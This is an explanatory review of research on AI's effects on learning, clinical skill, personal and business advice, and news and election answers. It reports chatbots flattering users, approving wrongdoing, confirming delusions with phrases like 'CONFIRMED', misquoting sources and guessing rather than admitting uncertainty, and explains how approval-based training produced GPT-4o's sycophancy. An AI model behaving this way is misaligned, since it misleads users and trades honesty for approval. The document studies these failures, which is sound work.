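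The students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information, which may explain why the result differs from the one in Turkey. The AI took over some of the writing, but the students were tested on their knowledge of the topic. In the Turkish trial, the chatbot solved problems for students who then had to solve similar problems in the exam. Whether a tool harms learning may depend on whether it does the work the student is supposed to learn. If so, testing the undergraduates on writing an essay alone might have given a less favourable result.

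### An AI that asks the questions

*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) tested a design similar to the guarded tutor, which withheld answers. Unlike the guarded tutor's problems, the question students investigated had no single right answer: how should a community respond to climate change? The study had 270 secondary school students in three equal groups. One group investigated the question with a chatbot that asked for evidence, raised objections and pointed out people the student had overlooked, but would not make the decision. The second did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help. The third covered the same content in ordinary lessons.

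Each student filled in worksheets before and after, covering seven steps of a decision, from defining the problem to monitoring the results. Total scores could range from 7 to 28.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation with AI | 12.3 | 18.3 |
| Investigation without AI | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 |

This study is more useful than a simple comparison of AI with normal teaching because its middle group investigated without AI. Students who investigated with AI gained 3.4 points more than those in ordinary lessons, but the middle group achieved about 60% of this advantage. The AI's own contribution was still sizeable ($d = 0.69$), and it was largest for planning how to carry out and monitor a decision.

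There are reasons to treat that figure with caution. Whole classes were assigned to each group, and not at random, so one good teacher could account for part of the difference. The chatbot also coached students in the kind of reasoning that earned marks on the worksheets. None of the 1,890 before-and-after comparisons, seven for each student, showed a decline. When people score written work by hand on two occasions, a few scores usually drop by chance, so the scorers may have favoured the later worksheets.

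Students who checked the chatbot's claims against their sources more often improved more ($r = 0.52$). Gousopoulos takes this as a sign that checking helps. But the number of messages students sent predicted improvement almost as well ($r = 0.50$), so both correlations may just reflect how hard students worked.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied adults just after they lost access to AI. In three online experiments with 1,222 people in the US, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked on fractions or reading questions. In the fractions experiments, the model already had the solution to each problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. They could skip any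 problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

| Unaided problems | Correct after AI | Correct, control | Skipped after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment gives a better estimate for fractions than the first. The first excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The check removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The second experiment screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. Its gap in correct answers was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

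These participants could already do fractions and were unlikely to have forgotten how within fifteen minutes. In all three experiments, the increase in skipping was about half as large as the drop in correct answers, so much of the effect may have been that people were less willing to try. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. The control group had also just had more practice, which may explain some of the difference. The experiments cannot show whether the effect would last until the next day, or whether people would have tried harder for money or a grade.

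How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they got 65% of the later problems right. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as the control group. These two groups of AI users had done similarly well on the first test, but they had chosen how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the result.

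### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

AI may keep students who copy its answers from acquiring a skill, and it may also cause experienced professionals to lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

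*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, with an average of 27.6 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced such an AI in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

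The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths, and doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose their skill in three months. The fall was also largest at the centres that started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates were partly due to luck.

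The examinations with AI add to these doubts. Their detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived, although a pooled analysis of randomised trials found that such tools raise detection by about 8 percentage points. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues still found the drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no measure of how rushed the doctors were. They suggest instead that the earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because their control groups included doctors who had already come to depend on it.

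If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something and paid less attention when it was off. They still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so they never stopped practising.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

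| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, appearing while doctors switch between working with and without AI and fading after they stop using it. But the AI had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two-year trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial makes a large, lasting loss less likely but does not rule out a small one.

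The clinicians at Penda Health, who seemed to learn from AI Consult, had to commit to a diagnosis or treatment before the software gave feedback on it. The colonoscopy AI marks a growth while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor has less chance to find it unaided. This difference in timing may matter more than how good the AI is, but nobody has tested the two arrangements against each other.

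### If the tool is always there

One could argue that losing a skill does no harm if the tool is always available. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) notes that people have long handed over memory and calculation to writing and machines, and have often specialised rather than declined as a result. Few people regret being slow at long division, for example. By this argument, an exam without AI tests students for a situation they will rarely face.

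Tools sometimes fail. Catherine Menon, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives the example of a cyberattack that leaves doctors without the AI they are used to. A hospital could prepare for this with backup systems, or by keeping a few people in practice at working without the AI.

The argument has a bigger problem when people need the skill to catch the tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a skilled user corrects 5 of the 10 errors without spoiling any right answers. If the user loses the skill and corrects only 1, the number of remaining errors rises from 5 to 9, even though the tool was always available. The Turkish students were in this position, because their chatbot was wrong about half the time and those who could not solve a problem had little chance of noticing.

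Losing skill does less harm as the tool improves. If the tool made one mistake in a thousand cases, the same loss of skill would let through less than one extra error per thousand. It also does less harm where people are already poor at telling when the AI is wrong, as in several of the medical trials. So the argument works for calculators and may come to work for some kinds of diagnosis.

But somebody has to check how reliable the tool is, and that takes people who can do the task without it. If a doctor and an AI both miss a growth, the patient may not learn of it for years. Some skills are also needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that a pupil who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a calculator that never makes a mistake.

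Aviation has faced this problem for longer. According to Bastani and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Regular practice without AI might protect doctors in the same way, but the Polish results suggest it may not be enough if doctors get used to AI help with their other cases.

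## Chatbot advice on personal and business decisions

People also ask chatbots for personal advice, such as whether to apologise to a friend. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI about a relationship. There is usually no correct answer to check such advice against, so developers often use people's approval to measure its quality, which can make a model sycophantic.

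### How a model learns to agree

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on how to reply. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. To estimate what people like, developers often train a second model, called a preference model, on human choices between replies.

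A chatbot can learn to flatter users without anyone asking it to. If people choose the agreeable reply slightly more often than its accuracy justifies, each round of training moves the model slightly towards agreement. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people can prefer replies that agree with the user even when these are no more truthful. Training signals that reward accuracy counteract this, so the outcome depends heavily on how much weight each signal gets.

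On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on its own, including an added reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

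None of OpenAI's tests before launch specifically measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions and launched. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured approval, which a sycophantic model is good at winning.

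By Sunday, usage and feedback showed OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

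### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, approve of what a user has done or plans to do. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models approved of the poster's behaviour in 51% of these posts. They also approved of 47% of the harmful acts in another set of 6,560 statements, one of which described putting a former supervisor's signature on some work.

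The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

The human approval rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design, which makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of quarrels. A set of 3,027 ordinary requests for advice gives a fairer comparison. People approved in 39% of these cases, and the models approved 48% more, which appears to mean 48 percentage points. But this rate counts only replies that clearly took a side, and a typical model gave 885 of those, fewer than a third of its total.

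Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns, so they had something at stake. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after approval than after disapproval.

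| | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. After disapproving replies from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after approving ones. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

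Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted the approving model more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. Some called it "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, people who thought an AI had written a reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

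The experiments compared approval with disapproval but had no group that received no advice. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took these as approval. Nobody can know who was at fault in the real quarrels, either. Some participants may have been right, in which case the disapproving chatbot misled them. The experiments show convincingly that a chatbot's approval sways people, but not whether an ordinary chatbot leaves them worse off than they would be without one.

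### Whether ordinary chatbots make people more extreme

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes, with 3,285 people, four topics and four models. Conversations with chatbots that the researchers had told to be sycophantic made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, but standard models had no such effect. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the sycophantic chatbots also raised people's opinion of themselves.

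In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), using a standard GPT model to discover a hidden rule made people more confident and less likely to find it. A model that agrees with a wrong guess is especially harmful in such a task, because people find the rule only by ruling guesses out.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested ordinary chatbots on a much wider range of choices and got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing $3 with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. People first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone or after talking it over for a few minutes with a chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT or with a more sycophantic version.

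The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the arguments it raised supported the person's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push these people apart. With the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments supported the person's leaning, and people's choices were about as far apart as without AI.

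Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that slanted advice still contains information. If 38% of the arguments go against what a person is inclined to do, some are probably new to them. Regular users may also expect some flattery and allow for it. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate, though only by 0.12 standard deviations. On the other tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, there is no way to tell whether moving closer together was an improvement.

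These findings fit those of Cheng and colleagues better than they first appear to. Both teams found that a more sycophantic chatbot does more to keep people at their initial positions. Any disagreement is about how an ordinary chatbot affects someone who would otherwise have decided alone, which only Conlon and Schwardmann tested. Their tasks also differ from quarrels, because a chatbot can work out a tax bill itself but has only one side's account of a quarrel. In a quarrel, it therefore has less to offer that could change the user's mind. The user's pride is also more likely to be at stake.

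### Signs of harm in real conversations

Experiments cannot show how often people meet these problems in everyday use. A team led by researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot in December 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, were interested in three things a conversation might do:

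- leave the user with a false belief, for instance by confirming a delusion
- replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, as when someone asks whether they are a good person
- take a personal decision or action out of the user's hands, such as what to write to a partner

They call the risk of any of these "disempowerment potential". To protect users' privacy, they had models read the conversations instead of people. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

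Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software, the most common use of Claude.

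Where there was a risk of false beliefs, Claude confirmed what the user already suspected more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. The user then came back with a bigger claim. Some users took technical glitches and coincidences as proof that someone was spying on them, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain".

In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. In another 0.018%, the user showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some of these people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, regretted it, and wrote afterwards, "It wasn't me."

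Sharma and colleagues also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because people do not know when they have been misled. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, which they often noticed. OpenAI had added the same kind of ratings to GPT-4o's training.

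Training on human preferences may not always make the problem worse. The team used a standard preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of such answers. The preference model was trained to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones. This may have offset users' taste for agreement, but it did not correct the behaviour.

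Conversation logs are a poor guide to how much harm the conversations caused. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they knew what a user did next only if the user mentioned it. Someone who left a good relationship on Claude's advice might never have written about it. But a person who already believed that the neighbours were spying on them might have believed it just as firmly without Claude. Only a comparison with similar people who did not use the chatbot could show how much harm it caused.

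The rates are also uncertain. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, which is not very demanding on a four-level scale. Small errors also matter more when events are this rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the conversations that users rated, but this may be because different people were leaving ratings, or because users had become more open about their problems.

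A single conversation also cannot show whether a belief lasts. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how people might let a chatbot form their beliefs for them, much as they let their phones store phone numbers. In a full case of belief offloading, a person adopts a belief because of what the AI told them, acts on it, and keeps thinking and acting in line with it later. For example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to shop and goes to the upmarket supermarket it suggests. Over time, they come to see themselves as part of a posh crowd they would not have chosen to join.

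Even when the belief in such a case is true, Guingrich and colleagues worry that the person never formed it independently. They also worry that most users rely on the same few chatbots, so a change to one model could shift the beliefs of a very large number of people in the same direction. Their paper is conceptual and offers no data on how often this happens. The GPT-4o update does show how quickly a company can change the advice its users get, even unintentionally.

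### A business adviser in Kenya

Business advice is easier to evaluate than advice about relationships, because researchers can look at profits. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues ran a trial from May to November 2023 with 640 small business owners in Kenya, including people who sold food or ran car washes. Half the owners could ask a GPT-4 adviser anything about their business over WhatsApp, as often as they liked. The other half got an online training guide.

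On average, access to the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The evidence that the adviser affected the two groups differently is stronger than the evidence that it helped the owners who had been doing well.

This was surprising because AI often helps weaker workers most on narrow tasks, such as drafting an email, where they can use the output as it is. Running a business also requires choosing which problem to work on and which suggestion to follow. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' own account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. Everyone got a mixture of generic suggestions and ideas suited to their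 business, but the two groups acted on different ones.

Weaker owners more often cut their prices and spent more on advertising, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough new customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that fitted their circumstances. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

Differences in owners' judgement could explain this result without sycophancy. "Lower your prices" is reasonable advice for some businesses and ruinous for others, and an owner has to know which kind they run. This explanation fits Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion about skilled people and AI errors, but it is less certain than the effects on profit, because the researchers randomised who got the adviser but not which advice owners followed. Weaker owners may instead have cut prices because they lacked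 the money or space to try anything else.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and four in five of the owners had never used generative AI. A newer chatbot that asked about costs and competitors before answering might give less generic advice, but its advice would still depend on owners knowing these details and reporting them accurately.

### Whether a franker chatbot would lose users

Sycophancy has persisted since 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no clear trend up or down since 2024.

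Making a model less sycophantic is easy, at least in tests. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions, then measured how often it agreed with users' stated views on one set of questions. They also measured how accurately it answered factual questions when a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer.

| Instructions | Agreed with the user's view | Accurate under pressure |
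|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then had about 400 people discuss policy questions with the model or use its feedback to improve an email. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the version without special instructions. Making the model more sycophantic than usual did not raise its ratings. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could have been due to chance.

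Current models may therefore be about as sycophantic as users want. A company would gain little by adding flattery, but might lose some goodwill by removing it. This would explain why sycophancy has neither grown nor disappeared. It would also mean competition for users is unlikely to fix the problem.

It is much harder to say how many users a franker model would lose. These studies asked for opinions after short sessions, and people who dislike a correction today may be grateful for it in a month. A company could find out by giving some users a franker model for several months and counting how many left. The accuracy-first version also did not clearly help people in Naveed and Fain's tasks. It lowered some people's confidence in their opinions, but its users changed their minds about as often as other users did, and their final emails were no better. But only about 50 people used each version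 in each study, so a modest benefit could easily have been missed.

How much trust a model loses by disagreeing may also depend on its tone. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, some replies were warm and human-like and others were neutral. The warm tone did not change how much approval swayed people's judgement of the quarrel, but it narrowed the gap in how much they trusted the approving and disapproving models' integrity. The narrowing was only just statistically significant. If the result holds up, a model that tells people they are wrong could keep more of their trust by doing so warmly.

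## Search summaries and chatbot answers about the news

Answers about the news are easier to check than advice about a quarrel, because there is usually a public record of what happened. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) cites surveys in which about 60% of Americans report reading the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. Only 10% of people ask a chatbot for news, according to the Reuters Institute's 2026 yearly survey, as reported in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

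### From question to cited answer

An answer engine turns the question into one or more searches, retrieves pages, picks out passages, has a language model summarise them, and attaches links to the claims. Each step depends on the one before, so if the engine retrieves the wrong page, the answer will be wrong even if the summary is accurate.

Most of the examples below come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a test of four assistants by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The testers saw only the finished answers, so matching an error to the step that caused it takes some guesswork.

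Chatbots can misinterpret questions about the news. When journalists asked Gemini why NASA astronauts were stuck in space, it instead answered whether anyone was stranded at that moment. It called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction films. Two astronauts had actually spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

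Some errors come from the pages a chatbot retrieves. Copilot's answer about bird flu mentioned a vaccine trial "underway in Oxford", but its source was a BBC article from 2006. Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as fact when asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute.

Someone asked Google when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma had entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. According to the AI summary, there was no record of his induction, but *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* in the Miami Herald reports that the summary linked to the organisation's list of inductees, which included Ma. The passage chosen for the model may have left out his name, or the model may have overlooked it. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they cannot see what text Google gives the model.

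AI tools can introduce errors when they write a summary. A BBC article quoted a union leader saying her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity changed this to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. In late May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then gave the date of his death.

*Attaching citations.* ChatGPT also named Francis, and one of its links led to the Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster. A bad link leaves the reader with no easy way to check whether the answer is true.

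### The broadcasters' test

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinions, and whether they separated fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

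| | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The assistants were about equally accurate, each making significant factual errors in 18–22% of its answers, so Gemini did badly because of its links and attributions. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with significant problems would have been about 34%.

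Answers about fast-moving stories had problems most often. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The share of answers that were false is much closer to the 20% for accuracy than to the 45%, which people often misread as that share. The sourcing figure may not apply to ordinary use, because each question asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few people ask for that, and it may have led the assistants to credit a broadcaster with things it had never reported.

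The judges also worked for organisations with a stake in the result. In its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU says it is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. Many of the errors are plain from the examples, so this stake doesn't make the ratings wrong. More importantly, nobody rated what a person would have learned from ten minutes with an ordinary search engine, so the study cannot show whether the assistants left people worse informed.

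The assistants were improving at the time. The BBC had run a smaller version of the test six months earlier, and between the two rounds the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in the BBC's results. The first round used paid versions of at least some assistants, so the real improvement may have been larger.

In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in its public appeals, according to Advanced Television. Those results cover GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. More recently, the company Forum AI put over 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure, like the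 EBU's 45%, is higher because it counts several kinds of failure.

### How accurate Google's AI Overviews are

Google's AI Overviews are the summaries at the top of its search results. The best recent measurement comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested them at the request of *The New York Times*. It ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers, in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two tests, Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, and the summaries' accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

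Oumi checked whether the cited passages supported every claim in each overview. Among correct overviews, the share with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56% over the same period. Only 39% of the Gemini 3 overviews were both correct and fully supported.

When asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. The answer linked to Facebook photographs that gave no opening date, a vague travel blog, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A reader who checked all three would have seen that the date was in doubt, but not which year was correct.

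An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi assumed that the model used only the passages Google linked to, but the model may also have used other parts of those pages, or pages that Google did not list. Oumi also checked whether every claim in an overview was supported, but checked only the answer to the question for correctness, so a long overview could easily fail the support test because of a side remark. Oumi sells tools for building models like the one it used to check support, and it reports checking that model's results by hand on just 25 accurate overviews.

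Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. The first objection matters little, because Oumi points out that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on the corrected version that Google prefers. The second is more serious because it affects the *Times* report that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million, but this calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA.

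Search seems to help a great deal. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search. If those tests were comparable to Oumi's, search removed about two-thirds of the errors.

The remaining errors are hard for users to catch, because a reader who does not know the answer can correct a wrong one only by following the links to check it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. BBC research cited in the EBU and BBC report found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. At 91% accuracy, such trust usually causes no problem, which is probably why it persists.

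### Questions about how to vote

A wrong date for an election does more harm than a wrong date for a museum because it can make someone miss their chance to vote. US voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and change from one election to the next, so a model that relies on its training data will often be out of date.

Before the November 2026 midterms, a nonprofit tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products, using the wording of popular Google searches. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's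 answers about voting were outdated or wrong, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Results can also depend on how researchers access a chatbot. A developer interface lets them send thousands of questions automatically, but it may leave out the standing instructions, filters and election safeguards that a company builds into its app. De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested five of their six models through developer interfaces, and they list this as a limitation.

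That test took place in June 2026 and covered ten states. The researchers compiled a full answer to each question from official sources, then compared the models' answers with it. Of the answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete. About 6% were outdated, another 6% were inaccurate and 16% left out something important. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late.

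The researchers conclude that 12% of the answers could seriously mislead a voter. But they define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline, so the share that could cause someone to lose their vote may be as high as 29%. They chose states with recent rule changes and lawsuits, so the models probably did worse than they would nationwide.

GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models did so between 61% and 66% of the time. The two best models cited very different numbers and kinds of sources, and across the whole test there was no clear connection between a model's citations and its accuracy. Counting links to official websites is therefore a poor way to judge an answer.

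In both tests, Spanish speakers got less help. In the June test, 71% of answers in English were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Neither test followed any voters, so nobody knows how many acted on a wrong answer. Some would have checked with their election office, but the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

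One remedy is for chatbots to stop searching the open web to answer questions about voting. OpenAI announced that from autumn 2026 ChatGPT would get its information on registration, polling places and deadlines from Democracy Works, a nonprofit, according to the newsletter anchorchange. ChatGPT's error rate in October is weak evidence that this worked, because OpenAI's model had already ranked first in June.

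### Why a model guesses

An AI tool could tell the user when it cannot find a deadline, but in the EBU and BBC test, the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini tried to "fill the gap with explanation" when the right answer was that nobody knew.

The EBU and BBC report quotes Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, who argue that models learn to guess because of how developers train and test them. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so it should always guess.

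Now suppose a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, a guess earns on average

$$p - k(1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p > k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of one point, guessing pays only when the model is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of three points, it has to be at least 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues suggest changing the tests so that they no longer penalise a model for expressing uncertainty.

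NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, also tests leading chatbots on topics in the news. Its data give some idea of what happens when chatbots stop declining to answer. The first row below comes from the EBU and BBC report, and the second from The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The other two rows are calculated from these, assuming that every remaining answer was acceptable.

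| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Gave false information | 18% | 35% |
| Gave an acceptable answer | 51% | 65% |
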